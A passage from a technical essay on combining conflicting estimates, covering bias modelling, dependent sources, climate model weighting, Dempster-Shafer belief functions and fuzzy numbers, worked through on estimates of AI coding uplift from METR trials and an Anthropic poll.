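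Small samples also make the ratio unstable. With three sources whose stated errors are accurate, it would fall between about 0.2 and 1.9 in 95% of cases. A ratio of 8.1 is clearly not due to chance, but three sources are too few to tell whether the right correction is 4 or 20.

Bodnar and Eriksson describe earlier simulations that applied the random-effects and Birge methods to data that fitted each other's assumptions. The random-effects intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the Birge intervals contained it less than half the time, so random effects is the safer default. But Bodnar and Eriksson's own test favoured the Birge method for the gravitational constant, so random effects isn't always the better choice.

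### Estimating the bias itself

Neither method uses what a modeller may know about the direction of a bias. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, ask assessors to estimate it. If the assessors expect a source's bias to be m, with variance v, then

adjusted estimate = y − m

weight = 1 / (s² + v + τ²)

The assessors first write down the exact question that the combined estimate should answer. For each study, they then describe an idealised version with the same aims but no flaws in execution. Differences between the real study and the idealised one are internal biases, which concern reliability, while differences between the idealised study and the target question are external biases, which concern relevance. For each bias, an assessor considers what effect the study would appear to find if the true effect were zero, and marks a range that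 is twice as likely to contain that apparent effect as not. Biases that grow with the size of the effect, such as the bias from giving the wrong dose, need a separate scale and slightly different formulas.

Turner and colleagues tried this on eight studies of an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to stop them from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. The treatment multiplied the odds of forming the antibodies by 0.28 (interval 0.17 to 0.46) before the adjustment and by 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) after it. The estimate changed little, but its variance almost tripled. The estimated τ² fell from 0.05 to zero, so the biases the assessors estimated and the added uncertainty were enough to explain the disagreement between studies.

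Suppose we want to estimate coding uplift at Anthropic in March 2026, when the company ran its poll. Assessors might judge, to use invented ranges, that METR's follow-up trial understates this uplift by a factor of 1.1 to 2, because developers withheld tasks and used older tools, and that the poll overstates it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. With these corrections, the pooled METR estimate rises from 1.07x to about 1.6x and the poll falls from 4x to about 2.0x. The combined estimate is 1.75x, with an interval from 1.1x to 2.8x. The adjusted sources no longer disagree by more than chance would explain.

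This works with only two sources because the assessors supply the extra information, so the result is only as good as their judgement. If they thought the poll overstated uplift by a factor of 1 to 2, the combined estimate would be 2.0x. In the medical example, the four assessors' separate results ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31, but all four had co-written the study and had discussed the papers together. Turner and colleagues also say that assessors shouldn't let a study's result influence their judgement of its bias, which would be hard for anyone who follows AI and already has an opinion of the 4x figure.

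Even so, this seems the best of the methods for coding uplift, because the likely direction of each bias is fairly clear. The work is also manageable. In Turner and colleagues' study, one person spent at least three hours per study completing a checklist, and each assessor then spent about two hours.

### Sound and broken sources

Another approach supposes that each source is either sound, so that its stated error is right, or broken, so that its error is much larger. If q is the probability that a source is broken, the likelihood of its estimate is

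p(y | true value) = (1 − q) × N(y; true value, s²) + q × N(y; true value, s² + b²)

where N(y; mean, variance) is the height of a normal curve at y, and b is the typical size of a broken source's extra error. The analyst multiplies the likelihoods of all the sources together, which amounts to considering every combination of sound and broken sources and weighting each by its probability. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* recommends a similar weighting of rival assumptions about measurement errors.

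Suppose METR's pooled result and Anthropic's poll each have a 50% chance of being broken, and b is 1 on the log scale, a factor of 2.7. The analysis then gives almost no chance that both are sound. It gives a 32% chance that only METR's result is sound, with uplift near 1.07x, and a 32% chance that only the poll is sound, with uplift near 4x. It gives a 35% chance that both are broken, with a wide distribution for uplift centred on 2.1x.

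The two 32% figures are equal because the prior probabilities were equal. A modeller can't tell from two conflicting sources alone which one is broken, so the answer depends entirely on their prior opinion of each. A third source can help decide between them, but only if it is independent. Entering METR's two groups separately lowers the chance that the poll is sound from 32% to 7%. That drop is too large, because both groups took part in the same trial, where developers withheld tasks, and the second group should therefore add much less evidence against the poll.

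### Counting dependent sources

All these methods can mistake repetition for confirmation. If n estimates have equally large errors with an average correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. (The seed questions discussed earlier need a different formula, because they go into a calibration score and not an average.)

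Respondents to Anthropic's poll, its earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's survey all had to imagine working without AI. If the correlation r between the surveys' errors is 0.6, an invented but plausible value, the three count as 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4 independent sources. A hundred such surveys would count as about 1.7, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

Sources can also be dependent because they use the same data. Turner and colleagues found that three studies they considered had compared their patients with the same group of untreated women, and kept only one. The overlap between estimates of coding uplift is harder to see. Greenblatt produced both Redwood Research's 1.55x and the private estimate of 1.7x that the AI Futures Project uses, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate sources. Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put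 the figure closer to 1.5x than 4x, so Greenblatt's guess may partly reflect their views. METR's staff likewise knew what its first trial had found when they answered its survey.

If the modeller can estimate the correlation between each pair of errors, the best weights follow from the covariance matrix. This is a table with the sources' variances on the diagonal and, for each pair, the product of their standard errors and their correlation. The modeller inverts the matrix, adds up each row and divides by the total. When the errors are independent, this reduces to inverse-variance weighting, as *From Many to One* (2021) explains for climate models. For two sources, the weight of the first is

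w₁ = (s₂² − r × s₁ × s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

This weight becomes negative if r is greater than s₂ / s₁, which is possible only for the less precise source. For METR's two groups, the threshold is 0.44. With a correlation of 0.6, the returning developers get a weight of −0.11 and the combined speedup is 1.02x, lower than the estimate for either group.

There is some logic to this, because with these numbers, whenever the new recruits' result is too high, the returning developers' result will on average be too high by 1.36 times as much. The returning developers' result was higher, which suggests that both results are too high and that the truth lies below the lower one. But the argument depends on knowing the correlation. At 0.3, the returning developers' weight would be +0.07, and two numbers from a single trial can't show which correlation is right. Some climate modellers require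 weights to be positive and add up to one, according to *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017). AI modellers should do the same, since a guessed correlation is a poor reason to give a source a negative weight.

Errors that tend to go in opposite directions partly cancel when estimates are averaged. When all the available models are about equally bad, *A Few Results about the Geometry of Model Averages* (2008) suggests choosing those whose errors are as negatively correlated as possible. By that reasoning, a trial that probably understates uplift and a survey that probably overstates it make a better pair than two surveys.

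### How climate scientists weight their models

Climate scientists have dozens of models, many of which share ideas or large parts of their code. The usual practice is to give every model the same weight, which they call "model democracy". Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed weighting each model by its performance and its independence:

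weight of model i = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The sum covers all the other models. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1. The top of the fraction shrinks as a model fits the observations worse. The bottom is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for a model with one exact copy. If three models fit equally well, and two are identical while the third is unlike them, the identical ones get 0.25 each and the third gets 0.5, so the copy doesn't change the combined estimate.

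The constants σ_D and σ_S set how strict the scheme is. A very large σ_D makes the weights equal, while a small one puts nearly all the weight on a few models. Knutti and colleagues checked their choice of constants by treating each model in turn as the truth and testing how well the others, once weighted, predicted its future.

They applied the scheme to Arctic sea ice, where equal weights are hard to defend because some models have almost no September ice today and others have more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Under a moderate-emissions scenario, weighting the models equally gave an inconclusive range for 2100. Weighting them with the scheme pointed to a nearly ice-free September, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

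One objection is that the scheme would penalise two independent models that resemble each other because both are right. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found that it mattered little in their case, because the models were much further from the observations than near-copies were from each other. It would matter a great deal for coding uplift, where each source supplies a single number, so two careful, independent trials that both found 1.5x would look like copies. It would be better to measure similarity by what the sources share, such as data, methods and authors, and ignore whether their answers agree.

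Fitting the past doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2010 finding that a model's skill at reproducing the present climate was only weakly related to how much change it projected. They report that equal weighting persists despite growing evidence against it, and that climate scientists still don't agree on how observations should constrain projections. They hope to make progress by testing models on observations after 2015, which the developers of current models didn't have when they built them. AI forecasters have much shorter records to test against and far fewer models to compare.

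### Detecting copies

Database researchers have written algorithms that look for copying directly, mainly to merge conflicting information from websites. These algorithms count shared mistakes as much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Accurate sources agree even without copying, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong.

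Suppose two datasets each list AI adoption in 20 industries. Each gets 20% of its own entries wrong, and every entry has ten equally likely wrong values. If the datasets are independent, the probability that both give the same wrong value for an entry is 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.4%. If one copies half its entries from the other, that probability is 10.2%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 26. A shared correct value multiplies them by only 1.125, and a disagreement halves them. Three shared mistakes, twelve shared correct values and five disagreements multiply the odds by about 2,100, which raises the probability of copying from 1% to about 95%.

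The algorithm then gives the suspected copier's vote less weight. The correct values are unknown at first, so it starts with a guess, such as the most common answer for each entry. It uses this guess to estimate each source's accuracy and the probability of copying, recalculates the answers with the new weights, and repeats until the answers stop changing. A widely copied mistake can make the starting guess wrong, because the mistake may be the most common answer.

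These algorithms suit large tables, such as adoption rates by industry or benchmark scores by model. They can't do much with coding uplift, where each source gives one or two numbers and nobody knows the right answer, so the modeller has to trace each figure by hand to the trial, poll or person it came from, and count each origin once.

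## Belief functions and discounting unreliable sources

Tracing every figure to its origin leaves the modeller with fewer sources, any of which may still be wrong. The modeller can lower a source's weight or widen its distribution, but must still assign all the probability to particular values. This is awkward if they think a survey has a 50% chance of being worthless and have no idea what the uplift is in that case. Belief functions let them assign that 50% to "don't know".

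### Masses on sets of answers

Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics behind belief functions in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), and Glenn Shafer developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Most people now call it Dempster-Shafer theory.

The analyst starts with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. For coding uplift, the list might be low (below 1.5x), middle (1.5x to 3x) and high (above 3x). For each source, the analyst divides a total mass of 1 among the answers. Mass works like probability, except that some of it can go to a set of answers instead of a single one. Mass on "low or middle" supports the pair without favoring either. Mass on the whole list means "don't know".

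Ha-Duong's *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model* (2008) gives the example of an urn in which a third of the marbles are white and the rest are black or red in unknown proportions. The masses are 1/3 on white and 2/3 on "black or red". Giving each colour a mass of 1/3 would instead describe an urn known to hold equal numbers of all three.

Two numbers summarise the support for an answer or set of answers A:

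belief in A = total mass on sets that lie entirely within A

plausibility of A = total mass on sets that share at least one answer with A

If an expert puts 0.5 on "low", 0.3 on "low or middle" and 0.2 on the whole list, "low" has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1. "High" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all pairs B and C whose shared answers are exactly A

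K = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), summed over all pairs with no answer in common

The analyst multiplies the mass that one source gives to each set of answers by the mass that the other source gives to each set, and assigns each product to the answers the two sets share. The products for sets that share no answers add up to K, the degree of conflict. The analyst discards K and scales up the remaining products to total 1.

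### Zadeh's objection

Suppose a modeller reads a trial as 0.9 for low and 0.1 for middle, and a survey as 0.9 for high and 0.1 for middle. These masses are invented, but they caricature the real evidence on coding uplift fairly well. The products are:

| | Survey: middle, 0.1 | Survey: high, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial: low, 0.9** | conflict, 0.09 | conflict, 0.81 |
| **Trial: middle, 0.1** | middle, 0.01 | conflict, 0.09 |

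The conflict is 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is all on middle, and scaling raises it to 1. Middle is therefore certain under the combined evidence, even though it had a mass of only 0.1 in each source.

In 1979, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to Dempster's rule with an example in which two doctors each give meningitis a 1% chance but put the other 99% on different diagnoses. When the rule combines their opinions, meningitis becomes certain. Such cases have led many researchers, including Smarandache and Dezert, to propose new rules.

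Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) defend Dempster's original rule in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*. The rule treats every source as fully reliable, so it takes a mass of zero on high as proof that the uplift isn't high. If the trial really rules out high and the survey really rules out low, only middle remains, however unlikely it looked before. Bayes' rule gives the same conclusion.

This defence is easy to test by moving a little of each source's mass from its favourite answer to the one it excludes:

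| Mass on the excluded answer | Combined mass on middle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |

The defence is right that the certainty comes from the zeros, but this helps little in practice. Nobody can tell from a trial of 16 developers whether the chance of a high uplift is 0.1% or 1%, and the table shows that the answer changes from 85% to 36% depending on which is used. Scaling also removes the conflict of 0.99 from the result, where it would have served as a warning. Anyone who uses Dempster's rule should therefore report the conflict, K, next to the result.

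According to Xu and colleagues, Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule only if the prior probability enters once, as the first piece of evidence, and all later evidence enters as likelihoods. A likelihood here is how probable the observation would be under each answer, scaled to total 1. This condition matters for forecasters because their stated probabilities already contain a prior. In one of the paper's examples, an event has a prior probability of 20%, and three independent observations would separately move it to 10%, 50% and 60%. The correct combined probability is 73%, but combining the three probabilities directly with Dempster's rule gives 14%.

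### Shafer's discounting

Shafer's remedy is to weaken each source before combining. With a discount rate α between 0 and 1,

new mass on A = (1 − α) × old mass on A, for every set A except the whole list

new mass on the whole list = (1 − α) × old mass on the whole list + α

*Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022) interprets 1 − α as the degree of belief that the source is reliable. For this purpose, a reliable source also has to be relevant to the parameter.

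Suppose the modeller discounts the trial at 0.2 and the survey at 0.5. The trial's masses become 0.72 on low, 0.08 on middle and 0.20 on "don't know". The survey's become 0.45 on high, 0.05 on middle and 0.50 on "don't know". Multiplying the masses gives 0.36 for low, 0.054 for middle, 0.09 for high and 0.10 for "don't know", with a conflict of 0.396. Dividing by the remaining 0.604 gives about 0.60 for low, 0.09 for middle, 0.15 for high and 0.17 for "don't know". The plausibility of low is 0.76.

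| Rate for trial | Rate for survey | Low | Middle | High | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Even a 1% discount removes most of Zadeh's paradox. In the last row, the trial has no discount, so it rules out "high" completely, regardless of the survey result.

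Swapping the two discount rates swaps the masses on low and high. With these masses, the ratio of low to high is the odds that the trial is reliable divided by the odds that the survey is. At rates of 0.2 and 0.5, those odds are 4:1 and 1:1, so low gets four times as much mass as high. The calculation therefore mostly restates how reliable the modeller already thought the two sources were.

A simulation also needs probabilities, so the modeller must divide the "don't know" among the possibilities. Philippe Smets, who developed a variant of the theory called the Transferable Belief Model, split each set's mass equally among its members. This gives 65% for low, 14% for middle and 20% for high. These shares depend on how the modeller listed the possibilities. Splitting high into "3x to 5x" and "above 5x" would raise its total share to 23% on the same evidence.

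Xu and colleagues show that reasonable probabilities can fall outside the range from belief to plausibility, so running the simulation at those two values doesn't test the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. If the modeller assigns all of the "don't know" in both sources to low *before* combining them, low comes out at 0.99, far above its plausibility of 0.76.

### Sources that err in a known direction

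A more serious weakness for coding uplift is that discounting treats an unreliable source as uninformative, but METR's follow-up probably erred low and the surveys probably erred high. If both did, the middle range should gain support. In the table, it never gets more than 0.11 once the modeller substantially discounts either source.

*Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) describes contextual discounting, an extension in which a source's reliability depends on the true answer. A modeller might decide that, even if the true uplift were in the middle, the trial would have found a low one and the survey a high one. The trial's mass on "low" then moves to "low or middle", and the survey's mass on "high" to "middle or high".

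Applying the ordinary discounts of 0.2 and 0.5 afterwards, and then Dempster's rule, produces no conflict and gives masses of 0.45 for middle, 0.36 for "low or middle", 0.09 for "middle or high" and 0.10 for "don't know". Splitting each set's mass equally among its members makes middle 71% likely, compared with 14% before. If only half of each mass moves, middle is 44% likely.

The numbers still depend on judgement, but about something specific. The result also agrees better with the bias-corrected estimate of 1.75x, which used the same information in another form. This is probably the best use of belief functions for coding uplift, because a set like "middle or high" can represent evidence that limits the answer from only one side.

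### Other ways to handle conflict

Most alternatives to Dempster's rule differ in where they assign the conflicting mass. Smets left it on the empty set, as a measure of contradiction. Ronald Yager moved it to the whole list, treating conflict as ignorance. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave each conflicting product to the two answers that produced it, so the mass from a conflict between "low" and "high" goes to "low or high". Catherine Murphy avoided most of the conflict by averaging the sources' masses first, then combining the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources and twice for three.

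| Rule | Discounting | Low | Middle | High | On sets of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Yager | None | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Dubois-Prade | None | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Murphy | None | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Dempster | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Yager | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Dubois-Prade | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
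| Murphy | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Yager's rule and the Dubois-Prade rule look identical here but retain different information. Without discounting, the Dubois-Prade rule assigns 0.81 to "low or high", which preserves the fact that the sources favour opposite ends of the range. Yager's rule assigns 0.99 to "don't know", as if the modeller had learned almost nothing.

The right behaviour depends on what the modeller believes about the sources. According to *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015), intersecting the sources' answers makes sense only if both sources are reliable. *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) describes the disjunctive rule, which takes the union of the answers and needs only one reliable source. For coding uplift, it is more believable that at least one of the trial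 and the survey is reliable than that both are, though both could be wrong.

Other researchers refined Murphy's method by giving more weight to sources whose masses are close to those of the other sources. With two sources this changes nothing, because the distance between them is the same for both. But if the modeller adds a second survey with the same masses as the first, a common version of the method cuts the trial's weight from 50% to about 8%. This is sensible for catching a faulty sensor, but it works very badly when the outlier is the only experiment and the surveys may all exaggerate for the same reason.

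### Separating weight from reliability

Yang and Xu (2013), in *Evidential reasoning rule for evidence combination*, proposed giving each source both a weight and a reliability. In their later framework, the weight w is the probability that an answer is true when a source of this kind points to it, while the reliability r measures how far the particular piece of evidence leads to correct conclusions. If w is the same for every answer, the source keeps a share of its mass equal to

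w / (w + 1 − r)

as Yang and Xu, in *Maximum Likelihood Evidential Reasoning*, show. The remainder doesn't become "don't know". It stays outside the list of answers until other sources determine where it goes. Xu and colleagues argue that this keeps the method consistent with probability theory, which Shafer's discounting is not.

If w and r are both 0.8 for the trial and both 0.5 for the survey, the sources keep 0.8 and 0.5 of their masses, as they did under Shafer's discounts. The rule then excludes the leftover and gives probabilities of 71% for low, 11% for middle and 18% for high. Here the two methods differ only in how they treat the leftover, because neither source had any "don't know" mass of its own.

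The formula is easy to misuse. A modeller might enter a study's relevance as its weight and its quality as its reliability. METR's first trial could then get a w of 0.1, because it tested early-2025 tools on other people, and an r of 0.95. It would keep 0.1 / 0.15, or two thirds, of its mass. With an r of 1 it would keep all of it, however irrelevant the trial was. To discount the trial for irrelevance, the modeller would have to lower the reliability as well, which defeats the purpose of having two numbers. Du, Wang and Qin also object to how the rule handles weight and reliability, and propose a replacement in *New evidential reasoning rule with both weight and reliability for evidence combination*. Du and Zhong do the same in *Generalized combination rule for evidential reasoning approach and Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence*.

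Sources that repeat the same error can also create false certainty. Yang and Xu give the example of nine jurors who all vote guilty, each with a weight and reliability of 0.5. Combining two votes gives guilt a support of 0.75, and combining all nine leaves only 0.2% of the mass uncommitted. That is reasonable if the jurors judged independently, as the example assumes, but nine surveys that shared one exaggeration would produce the same near-certainty.

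### Sixteen experts on climate sensitivity

Ha-Duong tested several of these methods on experts' conflicting estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate models depend on this number much as models that forecast AI depend on coding uplift. The estimates came from interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists that Morgan and Keith published in 1995. Each scientist gave a probability distribution. Fifteen of the distributions were fairly wide, but Expert 5 was certain that climate sensitivity was below 1.5°C.

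Ha-Duong divided the range from −6°C to 12°C into seven intervals and combined the opinions in four ways. The first three were plain averaging, Dempster's rule with a discount of 0.2 for every expert, and the disjunctive rule. The fourth was Ha-Duong's own method. Ha-Duong sorted the experts into four schools of thought and combined the opinions within each school using a "cautious" rule that avoids counting shared evidence twice, then combined the schools with the disjunctive rule, assuming that at least one school was right.

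Ha-Duong ran each method twice, first on the stated probabilities and then on a vaguer version. The vaguer version treats the stated probabilities only as reports of how the experts would bet, and uses the least committed masses that would lead to those bets. For example, a stated 0.9 for low and 0.1 for middle becomes 0.8 on low and 0.2 on "low or middle". A choice experiment in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* gives some support for this approach, since it indicates that standard interviews may understate how uncertain climate experts are.

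The table gives belief and plausibility, or a single number where they are equal.

| Method | Input | Below 1.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Stated | 0.23–0.24 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Discounted Dempster | Stated | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | Stated | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.86 |
| Schools of thought | Stated | 0.79–1 | 0–0.16 | 0–0.06 |
| Average | Vaguer | 0.07–0.69 | 0.27–0.93 | 0–0.45 |
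| Discounted Dempster | Vaguer | 0.02–0.03 | 0.97–0.98 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | Vaguer | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Schools of thought | Vaguer | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.61 |

The strangest result is the 0.79 for sensitivity below 1.5°C. In the three schools with several members, the experts' precise probabilities contradicted each other so much that between 86% and nearly 100% of the mass ended up as conflict. Expert 5 was alone in the fourth school, so the most extreme opinion among the experts dominated the result. Ha-Duong concluded that the method works only with the vaguer input. Even then, it can't rule out any sensitivity below 4.5°C, and its results depend heavily on how the experts are grouped. Merging two of the schools lowers the plausibility of a sensitivity above 4.5°C from 0.61 to 0.15.

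Ha-Duong regarded the discounted Dempster result as overconfident, because the rule treats 16 colleagues who share data and models as independent sources. The result also depends on an arbitrary discount rate. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples the probability of a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C. The narrow result has held up fairly well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered a value below 1.5°C very unlikely in 2007, and in 2021 gave 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range. But one case doesn't show that the rule is reliable, since it would have been just as overconfident if the experts had shared a mistake.

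Ha-Duong's main argument for using schools is that a theory shouldn't gain support merely because more people hold it. But the result here is vaguer, and a modeller who learns that two of the three ranges have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 has little to put into a simulation.

### Learning the discount rates

If a source has answered seed questions, an analyst can use those answers to choose its discount rate. Elouedi, Mellouli and Smets proposed the standard method in 2004. The analyst tries different rates, converts the discounted masses into probabilities, and keeps the rate that minimises their squared distance from the truth. Suppose a forecaster always puts 0.9 on one of three ranges, splits the rest equally between the other two, and is right 60% of the time. The best rate is about 0.53, which lowers the probability of the favoured range from 0.9 to 0.6.

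Yang and Xu instead fit weights and reliabilities together, by maximising the probability that the combined sources assign to the true answer in each case. They demonstrate parts of their framework on 6,300 simulated patient records, which is enough data to estimate a separate reliability for each source and each answer.

Fu, Yang and Yang (2015), in *A group evidential reasoning approach based on expert reliability*, estimate reliability without known answers. Experts assess the options, discuss them and then assess them again. An expert's reliability is the average similarity between their first assessment and their colleagues' second ones, with more weight for colleagues who agreed with the group at the start. The method cleverly prevents experts from raising their own scores by refusing to change their assessments. But the score measures agreement, so an expert whom the whole group wrongly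 ignores will look unreliable.

Belief functions don't seem to have been used in AI forecasting. Yang and Xu list applications of the evidential reasoning rule in healthcare, insurance, finance, engineering, energy and transport, among other fields, but not in AI forecasting. The closest work is on climate, such as Ha-Duong's study and *Combining statistical and subjective evidence*, in which Denœux merges measurements with expert opinion to predict sea-level rise. Discount rates could be learned for AI forecasters who have answered seed questions, but the rates for METR's trials and Anthropic's poll would have to come from judgement.

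## Fuzzy numbers and stated reliability

To use belief functions, a modeller has to divide coding uplift into ranges, so that 1.49x counts as low and 1.51x as middle. Fuzzy numbers don't have these sharp boundaries. In a fuzzy set, each value has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, rather than being either in or out as in an ordinary set (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026, *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods*).

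A fuzzy number is a fuzzy set of numbers whose membership rises to 1 and then falls. The most common kind is the triangular fuzzy number (a, b, c), where b fits best and nothing below a or above c fits at all:

membership of x = (x − a) / (b − a) between a and b, (c − x) / (c − b) between b and c, and 0 elsewhere

If an expert thinks that uplift is "about 1.7x, and surely between 1.4x and 2.2x", the modeller can write this as (1.4, 1.7, 2.2). An uplift of 1.5x then has a membership of 0.33, and 2x has a membership of 0.4.

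An alpha-cut is the range of values whose membership is at least α. The expert's 0.5-cut runs from 1.55x to 1.95x. Analysts do arithmetic on fuzzy numbers one cut at a time. To add two fuzzy numbers, they add the low ends of the two cuts at each α, then the high ends.

Defuzzification turns a fuzzy number into a single value. One method takes the centroid, the balance point of the triangle, which is (a + b + c) / 3, or 1.77x for this expert. Another averages the low ends of all the cuts, averages the high ends, and takes the midpoint of the two averages. For a triangle that is (a + 2b + c) / 4, or 1.75x. Dubois and Prade (2011), in *Mathware & Soft Computing Magazine*, prefer the midpoint because the midpoints of two fuzzy numbers always add up to the midpoint of their sum. Most other methods lack this property.

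Unlike probabilities, memberships don't have to add up to 1. In possibility theory, which Zadeh built on fuzzy sets, the possibility of a group of values is the highest membership of any value in it. The group's necessity is 1 minus the possibility of everything outside the group. For the expert above, "more than 2x" has a possibility of 0.4 and a necessity of 0, while "2x or less" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.6. An expert who knows nothing gives every value a membership of 1, without having to claim that all values are equally probable.

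### How an average hides a conflict

Suppose a modeller has three estimates of coding uplift and has rated the reliability of each from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Fuzzy number | Reliability | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | (1.0, 1.1, 1.3) | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Expert | (1.4, 1.7, 2.2) | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Survey | (2, 4, 6) | 0.3 | 0.19 |

The obvious way to combine them is to divide each reliability by the total of 1.6 and use the results as weights to average the corners of the triangles. The lowest corner is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.31 × 1.4 + 0.19 × 2, or 1.31, and the combined triangle is (1.31, 1.83, 2.46).

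The trial was the most reliable source and got half the weight, but the average excludes its entire range, which ended at 1.3x. It also excludes the survey's best guess of 4x. Anyone shown only the final triangle would think the sources broadly agreed on about 1.8x. The average could still be right if the trial erred low and the survey erred high, but the modeller would have to argue for that, and the formula can be applied without doing so.

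Taking the union of the sources' ranges preserves their disagreement. Each value gets the highest membership that any source gives it, so the result has peaks at 1.1x, 1.7x and 4x, and covers everything from 1x to 6x except a small gap between 1.3x and 1.4x. But the union ignores reliability and is hard to use. Its centroid is about 3.5x, because the vague survey has the widest triangle and therefore most of the area. Multiplying each triangle's height by the source's reliability lowers the centroid only to about 3.1x.

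Dubois and Prade describe a rule that handles reliability better. If a statement is certain only to degree r, every value that contradicts it keeps a possibility of 1 − r. For a fuzzy number, the rule raises every membership below 1 − r to 1 − r. The trial has a reliability of 0.8, so values outside its range keep a possibility of 0.2. Values outside the survey's range keep 0.7, and those outside the expert's range keep 0.5. The modeller then gives each value the lowest of its three memberships.

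| Method | Membership of 1.1x | Of 1.7x | Of 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty rule | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No value scores above 0.5 under the certainty rule. If the sources were consistent, at least one value would reach 1, so the shortfall measures the conflict. The rule ranks the trial's estimate highest without ruling out the others, which seems about right for these inputs. Oddly, an uplift of 50x also scores 0.2, though no source suggested it, so the modeller has to set an upper limit beforehand. As with discounted belief functions, the ranking mostly reflects which source the modeller trusted to begin with.

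### Rewarding agreement

When the sources are people, the modeller can instead ask them to resolve their disagreements. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, usually anonymously. The fuzzy Delphi method collects ranges or words instead of single numbers. In a version by Ishikawa and colleagues, each expert gives an interval, and the analyst combines the intervals into a cumulative frequency distribution to find the group's judgement.

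A common shortcut makes a triangle from the lowest, the geometric mean, and the highest of the sources' best guesses. For the three sources above, this gives (1.1, 1.96, 4). The triangle covers the full range of best guesses, but the two most extreme sources set its ends, and the sources' reliability has no effect. Entering the same survey twice would also move the peak from 1.96x to 2.34x.

Hsu and Chen (1996), in *Aggregation of fuzzy opinions under group decision making*, weight each expert by how well they agree with the rest. The similarity of two fuzzy numbers is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

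similarity of i and j = ∫ min(membership in i, membership in j) dx / ∫ max(membership in i, membership in j) dx

It is 1 for identical estimates and 0 for estimates that don't overlap. The analyst averages each expert's similarity to all the others and divides by the total, which gives that expert's relative agreement. Then

weight = β × importance + (1 − β) × relative agreement

where importance is the analyst's own opinion of the expert, scaled to add up to 1, and β sets how much that opinion counts. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the fuzzy numbers.

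In Hsu and Chen's example, three experts give overlapping estimates with pairwise similarities of 0.55, 0.36 and 0.67. With β at 0, the expert in the middle gets a weight of 0.39 and the other two get 0.29 and 0.33. Hsu and Chen list the smaller influence of an expert far from the others as one of the method's useful properties.

Like the similar refinement of Murphy's method, this backfires when sources share an error. Suppose an experiment gives (1, 2, 3) and a survey gives (2, 3, 4). Their similarity is 1/7, and each gets half the weight. Now a second survey copies the first, or simply repeats its mistake:

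| Sources | Experiment's weight, equal weighting | Experiment's weight, Hsu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, one survey | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Experiment, two identical surveys | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Experiment, three identical surveys | 1/4 | 1/16 |

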